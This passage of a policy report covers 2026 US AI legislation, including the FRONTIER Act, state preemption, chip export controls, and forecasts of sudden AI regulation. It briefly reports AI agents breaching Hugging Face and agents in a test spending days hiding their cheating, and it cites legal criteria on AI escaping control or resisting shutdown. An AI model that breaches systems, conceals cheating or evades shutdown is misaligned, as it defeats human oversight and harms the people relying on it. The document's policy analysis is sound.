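OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, including testing standards, independent assessments and incident reports, according to Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Developer support is one of the conditions that should make a sudden law more likely. But a single national rule would also spare OpenAI from complying with different state laws, and companies can support regulation in general while opposing each particular bill.

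Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman declined an invitation to testify. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told senators that about 700 agents had taken part in the breach and agents in the test had spent days trying to hide their cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, called the recent incidents "our warning shots".

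The senators accepted that the danger was real but disagreed about what to do. Hawley wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm suggested strict liability for deaths, injuries and damage to critical infrastructure, so victims would not have to prove carelessness or intent. Joni Ernst, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, worried that American limits would let China get ahead. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China's government, which censors the internet so heavily, would let AI agents operate unchecked. The disagreement over China did not follow party lines, so it is harder for either party to settle it by winning an election.

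In Kingdon's terms, the breach opened an agenda window but not a decision window, because Congress paid attention to it without passing a law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte said in mid-September he hoped the FRONTIER Act would get a committee hearing in November. The 11 bills came from other parts of the June draft, on subjects such as research, and none had reached the House floor.

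### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most developed federal proposal on catastrophic risk from AI. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Under the bill, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that such a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, escaping control, or carrying out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

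Larger developers have more duties, since each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it. The revenue and spending figures cover the previous three years.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a frontier model | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, register with the government |
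| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a government-licensed verifier that reports at least every six months |

The yearly auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety plan. The licensed verifier has the harder job of judging whether the plan is good enough, and must also examine models the company uses only internally. A company could pass its audit by following a weak plan, so the verifier matters more for safety.

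Critical safety incidents include theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model. Loss of control has no exception for tests, so a developer would probably have to report a breach like the one at Hugging Face. Large developers would also send the government a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Congress could therefore learn of problems that companies now disclose only voluntarily, although it would receive the incident reports only as anonymised yearly totals.

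The verifier's standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very profitable or medically useful model could lawfully carry more risk than a trivial one. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that developers, who have a strong incentive to release, would do this weighing themselves before a release. The verifier only partly addresses this objection, because it can declare the safeguards inadequate but can't block a model. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

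The commerce secretary could then restrict or suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could take effect before the department had finished its assessment, and without notice if the danger was too urgent to allow it. It would last at most 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with new findings. Breaking an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations could bring ten years in prison.

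The bill would give emergency action a much stronger legal basis than the export-control letter of June 2026 had. The department would have to give reasons, notify Congress within three days and rescind the order when the danger had passed. Such an order would also be the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But the June letter might have escaped that limit, because the department could have described it as a control on foreign access. Courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until a final one replaced it. A model could therefore be restricted for more than a month before a judge looked at the evidence, whereas the June controls lasted 18 days.

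Most of the bill would take effect slowly. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the main rules, and large developers would have a year to publish their safety plans. Very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after the department had licensed the first verifier with room for clients. If the president had signed the bill in December 2026, these parts would have had little effect before 2028. The emergency power has no such delay, so a sudden law can change enforcement long before it changes safety practice.

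### State law and the November rewrite

Preemption, the displacement of state laws by a federal one, has caused the most trouble for Obernolte and Trahan. Their June discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the federal audit and transparency duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. The draft's main duties applied to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The 269-page draft also covered fraud, education and jobs.

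The July bill was narrower but permanent. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers covering outside audits, incident reports or disclosure about catastrophic risks. States could still protect children, regulate the people and companies that use AI, and enforce general laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets. The narrowing won over some critics, including the consumer group Public Knowledge, but Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected that the preemption had no end date.

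On 19 November, after the election, Trahan published an outline under which the federal rules would override only state laws that protect people less. The outline would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Trahan had released no full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

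A floor is better for safety if states write sensible rules, because states can respond to new dangers without waiting for Congress. It is worse for companies that want one national rule. Someone would also have to decide which law protects people more. A state might require faster incident reports but weaker audits than federal law does, and a court could take years to compare the two. The change may also lose Republican votes, which the bill would still need in 2027.

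Two rival bills differ from the FRONTIER Act mainly in who decides whether a model is safe to release. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make the voluntary government review of June 2026 compulsory. Developers would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a model, which could be extended by another 30, and would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the agency missed its deadline, the company could release the model. The review would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

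The Sanders–Casar bill goes much further. It would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency had safety rules in place. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission and to keep running when someone tries to shut it down. The agents that broke into Hugging Face arguably met the second criterion already. If a model needs to meet only one, the ban could cover systems that few people would call superintelligent.

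### What the election changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

These results show that AI has become an election issue, but they are poor evidence of a mandate for frontier safety rules. The poll combined AI with data centres, so voters angry about electricity bills would have given the same answer as voters afraid of losing control of AI. The ballot measures dealt only with buildings, and someone who votes for a quieter town or cheaper power may have no opinion on whether a verifier should inspect OpenAI.

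The new majorities are also too small to pass most laws alone. The Senate generally needs 60 votes to end debate, so 56 Democrats need four Republicans. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House, even if every Democrat voted to override. Senate Democrats themselves used the 60-vote rule to block a bill on data centres that the House had passed 417 to 3 in September. The bill would make state regulators consider charging large data centres for the grid upgrades they need. In the Senate, 57 senators voted in favour and 43 against, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) reports.

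From January, Democratic committee chairs can hold hearings, demand documents and compel witnesses without Republican votes, so an executive could not simply decline an invitation as Altman did. Investigations could help establish what happened in an incident and who was responsible. They could also delay legislation if committees compete over it. Some incoming chairs have already lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their work.

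States may act sooner than Congress. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and won full control of government in six more states. A new safety law in one state would also affect models used in other states, because developers rarely build a separate model for each state. It would also make the dispute over federal preemption more consequential.

### A group for the next incident

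In November, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. George Whitesides, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran chair the caucus, which has more than two dozen members. Lau and colleagues say one of its planned jobs is rapid response. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, members would use their contacts in industry, government and intelligence to work out the cause and advise Congress.

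This is a sensible step towards the fast investigations that Leicht and Chatham House both called for. A small group with established contacts could correct a wrong explanation within days. But a caucus is an informal group of legislators with no power to demand records or testimony. It would depend on what companies chose to tell its members, and a company facing a lawsuit would have good reason to tell them little. One advocacy group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach the day before Hawley's hearing.

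The caucus would be much more useful if a law also required companies to report incidents. Without such a law, its members could respond quickly only to the incidents they heard about.

### The Nvidia affair and chip controls

The event that moved Congress furthest towards an AI law in 2026 was a scandal over alleged Chinese espionage, which had little to do with AI escaping control. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer, and critics had already accused it of helping China obtain restricted chips. Huang acknowledged an affair on 8 November and resigned four days later. The board reinstated him on 23 November under pressure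 from President Trump. Huang has said he never believed the former executive was a spy, and Beijing calls the allegations unfounded.

Members of both parties used the scandal to demand limits on chip sales to China. Advanced chips are the main physical input to frontier AI, so these limits affect who can train the strongest models. Supporters wanted to attach three bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century, because measures that might fail alone are more likely to pass as part of it. A Brookings scholar argues in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would find it hard to veto the whole package because he wants more military spending.

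On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last leader to approve the three bills for the final package. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, they would do the following:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and others of similar power for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries.
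- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and would impose American controls on foreign companies if negotiations failed. Negotiators softened a ban on servicing existing machines into a requirement for permission.

On 4 December the leaders had still not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it. The details could still matter. Lau and colleagues describe a November version of the AI Overwatch Act as a permanent ban, which is very different from an 18-month one.

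These proposals predate the scandal. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on the move to put them into the defence bill. But the scandal weakened the opposition to them. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, had led a lobbying campaign that got a similar measure removed from the defence bill during the final negotiations. In 2026 the scandal broke just as negotiators reached that stage, and the company's best-known advocate became an embarrassment to his allies.

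The election happened in the same weeks, so nobody can tell how much the scandal contributed. Republican leaders had a reason to pass chip controls on their own terms before they lost their majorities. The administration had also worked on the text of two of the bills, though it had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). All three bills might have passed without the scandal, but it most likely improved their chances and made them harder to weaken at the last minute.

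Executive action was faster here too. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule barring Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through overseas data centres. A week later it added Megaspeed to its list of companies that need a licence to buy American technology. Officials had spent months investigating Megaspeed without taking that step.

Opponents of the chip bills argue that the bills would repeat a mistake Congress made in 1998. After reports that American satellite companies might have helped China improve its rockets, Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. A former congressman who voted for the 1998 measure recounts this history in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) and expects the chip bills to help Huawei, Nvidia's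 Chinese competitor, in the same way.

This objection is serious in the long run, because a protected home market gives Huawei customers and money for research. It is weaker over the next year or two, because China can't quickly replace the most advanced chips or the machines that make them. How much the bills would reduce AI risk therefore depends partly on how soon the most dangerous systems arrive.

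### The push for fewer rules

Supporters of deregulation have had just as much trouble passing a law. In 2025 they tried to attach a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a large tax and spending bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Congressional negotiators left a similar proposal out of that year's defence bill despite Trump's support, according to MeriTalk's *NDAA Drops AI Moratorium, TMF Renewal, but Packs Major Cyber Provisions*.

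After Congress refused to act, Trump turned to an executive order, which needs no vote. The order, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one relies on lawsuits and withheld funding.

The federal pressure had some effect. Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. In Utah, a Republican's bill on frontier safety passed a state House committee without dissent but died in the state senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.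 But Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that the technology industry had asked him to veto. State legislators may have had their own doubts about the Colorado and Utah measures, so the federal pressure was probably one cause among several.

In Europe, the main fight became whether to postpone existing duties. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the latest date would have been August 2028. The Commission argued that companies could not comply properly before the technical standards were ready.

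The European Parliament and the member states' governments have to approve such a delay, because the original dates are in the Act itself. Opponents of regulation in Washington can win by preventing a vote, but once the AI Act had passed, opponents in Brussels needed a new law to delay its duties. The proposal also left in place the main duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, so its direct effect on catastrophic risk would be small.

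### The law in early December 2026

By 5 December Congress had passed neither a law on the safety of frontier models nor one that overrode the states' AI laws. The safety statutes in California, New York and Illinois remained the main American laws written to address catastrophic AI risk. Congressional leaders had approved the chip controls, but Congress had not yet voted on them. Any bill that has not passed expires when the new Congress meets on 3 January, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and its rivals would have to reintroduce them.

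Four and a half months is too short to conclude that the Hugging Face breach failed as a focusing event, since Congress took much longer than that to pass Dodd-Frank after the financial crisis. A fair test needs a deadline that analysts set in advance, perhaps July 2028, and a clear idea of what would count as a policy response. If Congress passes compulsory incident reporting in 2027, its sponsors will cite the breach, but the election, the June draft and OpenAI's support for such rules will be equally plausible explanations.

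## Forecasts and surveys about sudden AI regulation

Forecasters routinely fix an outcome and a deadline in advance, as a fair test of the Hugging Face breach would require.

### What forecasters expect

The most relevant forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked its panel of AI experts when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25 per cent chance by 2028, 50 per cent by 2030 and 75 per cent by 2034. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, also gave 50 per cent by 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel has 339 experts from industry, academia and policy.

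Panellists who expected an early restriction thought Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos showed that models were already dangerous enough. Those who expected a late one thought companies' own restraint would replace state action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may publish it.

Most other forecasts come from websites that anyone can join. On Metaculus, people enter probabilities and the site combines them. People bet play money on Manifold and real money on Polymarket, and the price of a bet serves as the probability. Participation varies widely. By late July 2026, 820 people had answered a Metaculus question on whether the U.S. would enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order, and 86 had answered one on whether a new international organization focused on AI safety would be established before 2029. A Manifold market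 on an international moratorium had nine traders.

| Outcome | Deadline | Chance | Forecast from | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A US law requires cybersecurity around AI models | Before 2030 | 85% | June 2026, Metaculus | 59 |
| The US, Britain or the EU restricts a model's first release | By 2030 | 50% | May–June 2026, Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel |
| At least three G7 countries join a new AI safety body | Before 2029 | 35% | July 2026, Metaculus | 86 |
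| The US government takes control of an AI company or project | Before 2029 | 23% | June 2026, Metaculus | 111 |
| An international moratorium on frontier AI | Before 2034 | 23% | March 2026, Manifold | 9 |
| A US statute or executive order imposes a new AI safety requirement | Before 2027 | 21% | July 2026, Metaculus | 820 |
| The US and China agree to limit frontier AI | Before 2029 | 9% | June 2026, Metaculus | 144 |

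The odds are mostly lower for rules that would be more demanding for companies or need more governments to agree. The 85 per cent for a cybersecurity law is not surprising, because it could be a modest clause in a bigger bill. The odds of a moratorium seem too high by comparison, since a serious one would need both the United States and China to agree. Its later deadline explains part of the gap, and the fact that the market has nine traders probably explains much of the rest.

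Forecasters gave even lower odds to a voluntary pause. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) asked about a safety pause on all large training runs before 2026. In mid-2025, 85 people put the chance at 2.5 per cent, and no such pause happened.

In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five policy experts how likely it was that a government-led project would build the first AI above a specified level, assuming it was built in the United States by 2035. The average answer was 34 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 11 to 61. Participants thought a government-led consortium was the most likely form, at 14 of the 34 percentage points. A nationalised company accounted for only 4 points, and legal compulsion of a private company for 3.

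### What forecasters missed before June 2026

Forecasters mostly gave low odds to anything like the change in American policy in June 2026. A year earlier, 72 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) put the chance of a formal government veto over the deployment of frontier AI before 2028 at 10 per cent. In October 2025 Metaculus forecasters put the chance of mandatory federal safety checks before January 2029 at 25 per cent. *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* (Miller, 2026) reported that the odds of such a bill on Polymarket were 13 per cent on 30 May, three days before President Trump signed his order. Commentators were similarly cautious. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that American regulation would face obstacles if Chinese companies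 caught up.

None of these forecasts has turned out wrong by its own criteria. The Metaculus question about 2026 counts only a statute or an executive order that imposes a new safety requirement on private companies because of a model's general capabilities. The June order was voluntary and the export-control directive was a letter from a department, so neither counted, and the forecast could still stand at 21 per cent in late July, after both. In May, one trader on Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* used a language model to work out the odds and moved from 12 to 45 per cent on news that the White House was studying a vetting system. The trader correctly anticipated the order but may still lose the bet.

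Under the wording of the expert panel's question, the Forecasting Research Institute did not count the directive as a restriction on a release, because Fable 5 had already been public for three days when the directive arrived. If the directive had arrived four days earlier, an event with a median forecast of 50 per cent by 2030 might have happened before the survey closed.

One question, listed on the page for Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), came close to describing the event. It asked whether the United States would restrict use of generative AI through programming interfaces, but its deadline was the end of 2025. Forecasters also gave fairly high odds to national-security controls. Metaculus' *Will the US government mandate security clearance* (2025), about the research leaders of the top companies, stood at 40 per cent. The forecasters seem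 to have anticipated the motive for the controls but not the form they would take. The critic at the Foundation for American Innovation who predicted involuntary preapproval on the day of the order was more accurate than any of these forecasts, perhaps because a written prediction doesn't have to specify the legal form.

Forecasters have been much better at predicting that Congress would not act. The crowd at the RAND Forecasting Initiative gave a 1 per cent chance that the U.S. federal government would enact legislation substantively regulating AI before 2026, and Congress passed no such law. The question excluded executive orders.

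### Why popular rules don't pass

Large majorities of Americans say they want AI regulated. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Fox News, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll in which 77 per cent of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. They split 51 to 49 on whether to coordinate with other countries. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll in which 64 per cent held that view and eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority.

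Few people want to stop AI altogether. Most people in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they also expected medical breakthroughs and wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. They preferred to slow AI development down. A temporary pause falls between slowing and stopping, so campaigners for and against one can both cite this poll.

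Legislators care less about how many people hold an opinion than about how many will vote on it. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found that 44 per cent of voters called AI very important to their vote, against 84 per cent for the economy, placing AI eleventh of sixteen issues. Suppose 80 per cent of voters favour an AI law and 20 per cent oppose it, but only 1 per cent of supporters would change their vote over it, compared with 10 per cent of opponents. A senator who backs the law would gain 0.8 per cent of the electorate and lose 2 per cent. Gun policy has worked roughly like this. After Sandy Hook, the Senate rejected background checks that about nine in ten Americans supported.

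Neither party has much of an advantage on AI either. In the September poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on the subject, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither. Support for "regulation" in a poll also doesn't show which bill a respondent would favour. Fortune (2026) describes lawmakers fighting over whether states may regulate AI at all instead of uniting behind one proposal, and almost no polls cover that question.

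Data centres come closer to putting real pressure on politicians. Pew Research Center found that 61 per cent of voters dislike leaders who support building them nearby, and only 8 per cent like such leaders. Politicians can see that as an electoral risk, which may be why ballot measures on data centres passed in November while bills on frontier safety remained pending.

### Forecasts that begin with "if"

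The polls and forecasts so far describe opinion and odds under current conditions. Someone planning for a shock needs a conditional forecast of how likely rule R is if event E happens. This is P(R | E), the probability that both happen divided by the probability of E.

Metaculus runs conditional questions in pairs. Forecasters give one answer assuming the condition comes true and another assuming it doesn't. Once the condition is settled, the site scores the answer whose assumption held and annuls the other. In one pair, twelve forecasters estimated when AI would be able to develop AI software. They said July 2028 if the United States restricted computing power before 2026, and April 2027 if it did not. The United States imposed no such restriction, so the predicted 15-month delay cannot be tested.

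This is a serious weakness for rare events. If a disaster has a 5 per cent chance, the site will annul the forecast about its aftermath 19 times out of 20, so forecasters have little reason to think hard about it. In Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, 34 people gave a 78 per cent chance that the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people before 2050. That question will be scored only if such a disaster happens, and "insufficient" would be hard to judge even then.

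Conditional forecasts also don't show whether one event would change the chance of another or only be evidence about it. Eleven Metaculus forecasters gave a US–China AI treaty a 1 per cent chance if the US banned TikTok or forced its sale, and a 5 per cent chance if it didn't. They may have thought a ban would anger the Chinese government, or only that it would reveal how bad relations already were. A government deciding whether to ban TikTok would need to know whether the ban itself would make a treaty less likely.

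In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, half of them worried about extinction from AI and half sceptical. The institute calls this kind of exercise adversarial collaboration (*About FRI*). The participants debated for weeks and looked for cruxes, meaning facts that would change their minds. At the end, the median worried participant still put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20 per cent, and the median sceptic at about 0.1 per cent.

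A leading crux was whether an evaluation group would find an AI that could replicate itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics expected such a finding to raise their estimate from 0.1 to 1 per cent, which would still be far closer to their original estimate than to the other side's. A series of escalating disasters that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage would have raised their estimate only from 0.10 to 0.25 per cent.

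This is evidence against the view that a warning shot would end the argument among experts, but it is weaker evidence about regulation. A sceptic might barely change their risk estimate after a warning shot because they expect governments to respond strongly, which would keep the later risk low. People can also support strict rules to prevent a disaster with 50 deaths without believing that AI could cause extinction. In addition, these were 22 people predicting their own future opinions, which people don't do especially well.

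### From a shock to a lasting rule

Forecasters often break a hard question into steps. Suppose one wants the probability that a disaster this year leads to a lasting rule on AI. The numbers here are invented:

- A shock happens this year: 0.5
- People blame it on AI: 0.6
- A binding rule follows within a year: 0.2
- The rule lasts two years: 0.5

The product is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3 per cent. This is correct only if each number assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. In practice people tend to estimate each step for an average case and multiply the averages, although the steps depend on each other. Suppose half of all shocks are severe and half are mild:

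| | Blamed on AI | Rule follows | Rule lasts | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe shock | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 22% |
| Mild shock | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.5% |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 11% |

The averages match the original chain, but the answer is now 0.5 × 11 per cent, or nearly 6 per cent, about twice the original. The original chain can also give too high an answer. If legislators write worse rules when they are frightened, so that rules last in 30 per cent of severe cases and 70 per cent of mild ones, the answer falls to 2.6 per cent.

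*AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports on a conference panel in June at which Simon MacDougall, a privacy and AI strategist, said that timing, media reaction and the way shocks combine can matter more than an event's size. Another speaker said that society tolerates very little harm to children. A scandal about a chatbot and a few teenagers might therefore lead to a rule faster than a costly cyberattack would, though the rule would probably be about children.

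The chain also leaves out every route to a rule that doesn't start with a disaster. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the administration's change of attitude to the Mythos announcement, which hurt nobody. A new majority in Congress or a clause in the defence bill could also lead to a rule. The expert panel's forecasts suggest that such routes matter a lot. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in one event before the end of 2050, and a 25 per cent chance that this would happen by 2031 if it happened at all. Multiplying the two gives about a 16 per cent chance of such an event by 2031. Medians from separate questions don't combine exactly, but 16 per cent is far below the 50 per cent chance that the same panel gave to a restricted release by 2030.

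If the other routes have a 7 per cent chance of producing a lasting rule this year, and are independent of the first, the total chance is 1 − (0.97 × 0.93), or about 10 per cent. At 10 per cent a year, the chance of no lasting rule in five years is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the chance of at least one is 41 per cent.

This assumes that the chance of a rule is the same each year, regardless of what happened in earlier years. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that political conditions either permanently prevent a rule or allow a 20 per cent chance of one each year. The chance in the first year is still 10 per cent, but the chance over five years is only 34 per cent, because each year without a rule makes it more likely that conditions permanently prevent one.

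### Scenario writers and underwriters

A chain like this can include only the shocks someone has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the central problem in estimating catastrophic risk from AI. Drug regulators know what liver damage looks like and need only estimate its frequency, but nobody can list the events that need probabilities for frontier AI. People also tend to judge how bad future events could be by the worst past one, which the paper calls the Lucretius problem.

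Their model is terrorism insurance, where a US government programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from detailed hypothetical attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of caesium-137 explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, in a light wind from the southwest. With these details, an insurer can look up which of its customers have offices downwind.

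The proposal for AI has three steps, which institutions would repeat:

1. Scenario writers produce detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, including what causes them and what could limit the damage.
2. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, estimate each scenario's probability and cost.
3. Decision-makers combine the estimates into a summary of the risk.

The simplest mathematical model comes from insurance. Total losses up to time *t* are X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t), where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the cost of one. If frequency and cost are independent, the expected loss is the expected number of catastrophes multiplied by the expected cost of each. A type of disaster that happens once every fifty years on average and costs $100 billion would have an expected cost of $2 billion a year. Each round of writing identifies some events that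 nobody had imagined before, which underwriters can then quantify.

The best part of the idea is that different people write a story and judge how likely it is. People who have spent weeks on a story find it convincing, but an underwriter who had no part in it can point out that it depends on six unlikely failures. Carpenter and colleagues therefore expect the process to temper exaggerated fears as well as complacency.

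In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, ran a two-day workshop where mixed teams of experts and forecasters worked with scenarios for 2030. An average of five or six people answered each question. In one team's scenario, terrorists in 2026 use a model at the level of GPT-5 to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the outcry leads to an international pause. The scenario put GPT-5 in mid-2025, which was almost exactly right. It also assumed that China would not have trained a model as good as GPT-4 by the time of the pause, but Chinese developers did so within about two years. It is unclear what would happen to the pause without that assumption.

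The harder problem is that underwriters would have no past claims from an AI catastrophe to learn from. They price fire and hurricane risk well because they have thousands of claims, so their AI estimates would also be judgements, though made by people with better habits for estimating risk. The proposal also covers harm rather than law. The same pairing could be used for policy, with one team describing how a rule might pass and another estimating its probability. The events of June 2026 suggest that describing the routes would be the more valuable part.

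### Thin evidence and feedback

The skill of people who forecast federal AI laws is hard to judge because they get perhaps one or two results a year, while weather forecasters get one every day. So far the result has nearly always been that no law passed, so a forecaster who gives every law a 5 per cent chance will look skilled until one passes.

Small differences in a question's wording can matter as much as the politics. A 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* gave a 16 per cent chance that the United States and China would be party to an AI treaty by 2030, and a 26 per cent chance that they would sign one. Some of that gap is reasonable, because governments often sign treaties they never ratify. Five traders had put Manifold's *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model* at 40 per cent in June 2026. That question excludes any restriction a company accepts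 without a legal duty, so OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request would not count. Experts can also misdescribe questions. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected an early report on its panel after a blogger pointed out that, for one question, it had presented panellists' predictions of what the panel would later conclude as ordinary probabilities.

Market odds can also reflect the bets of very few people. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026) found that 1 per cent of accounts controlled 68 per cent of the midterm betting on Polymarket. The market on an AI safety bill was far smaller, having drawn about $99,000 in total by the end of May. A lobbyist could probably make a bill look unlikely to pass by moving its odds, and this would cost less than a newspaper advertisement.

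Forecasts about AI regulation may affect what people do. A donor who reads that a bill has a 13 per cent chance of passing may support something else, which lowers the bill's chance. If the forecast is high, a company's lawyers may prepare for the rule, which makes it easier to accept, or its lobbyists may fight it harder. Some of the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel work in AI policy, so they are partly forecasting whether their own work will succeed.

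One proposal would formally tie regulation to forecasts. Forecasters would keep a running estimate of the chance that a model causes a disaster, and regulators would step in when the estimate passed a set level and withdraw when it fell. If this prevented disasters, the forecasts would look like false alarms. A developer facing a pause would also have a strong incentive to dispute the forecasts or hire its own forecasters.

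## Models of how a sudden rule changes AI risk

A forecast can estimate whether a rule will be adopted, but not whether it would make AI safer, which depends on how developers respond. Researchers use mathematical models to trace those responses because building a model requires stating every link between the rule and the danger. Readers can then change one assumption and see how the result changes.

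### Six ways a rule can change risk

A sudden rule most obviously changes the pace of AI development. Slower development gives researchers longer to learn how to control AI, and gives hospitals and banks longer to repair their software. The extra time helps only if people use it for this work. If a pause also stops safety researchers from studying better models, or if developers use it to stockpile chips, the same danger may arrive later but build up more quickly.

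A rule can also change how much effort goes into safety. Required tests lower risk if they catch problems that developers would have missed or ignored, but a hurried rule may require the wrong tests. The June 2026 order covers only hacking, so a developer that moved staff from biological testing to prepare for the government's review could end up with a more dangerous model.

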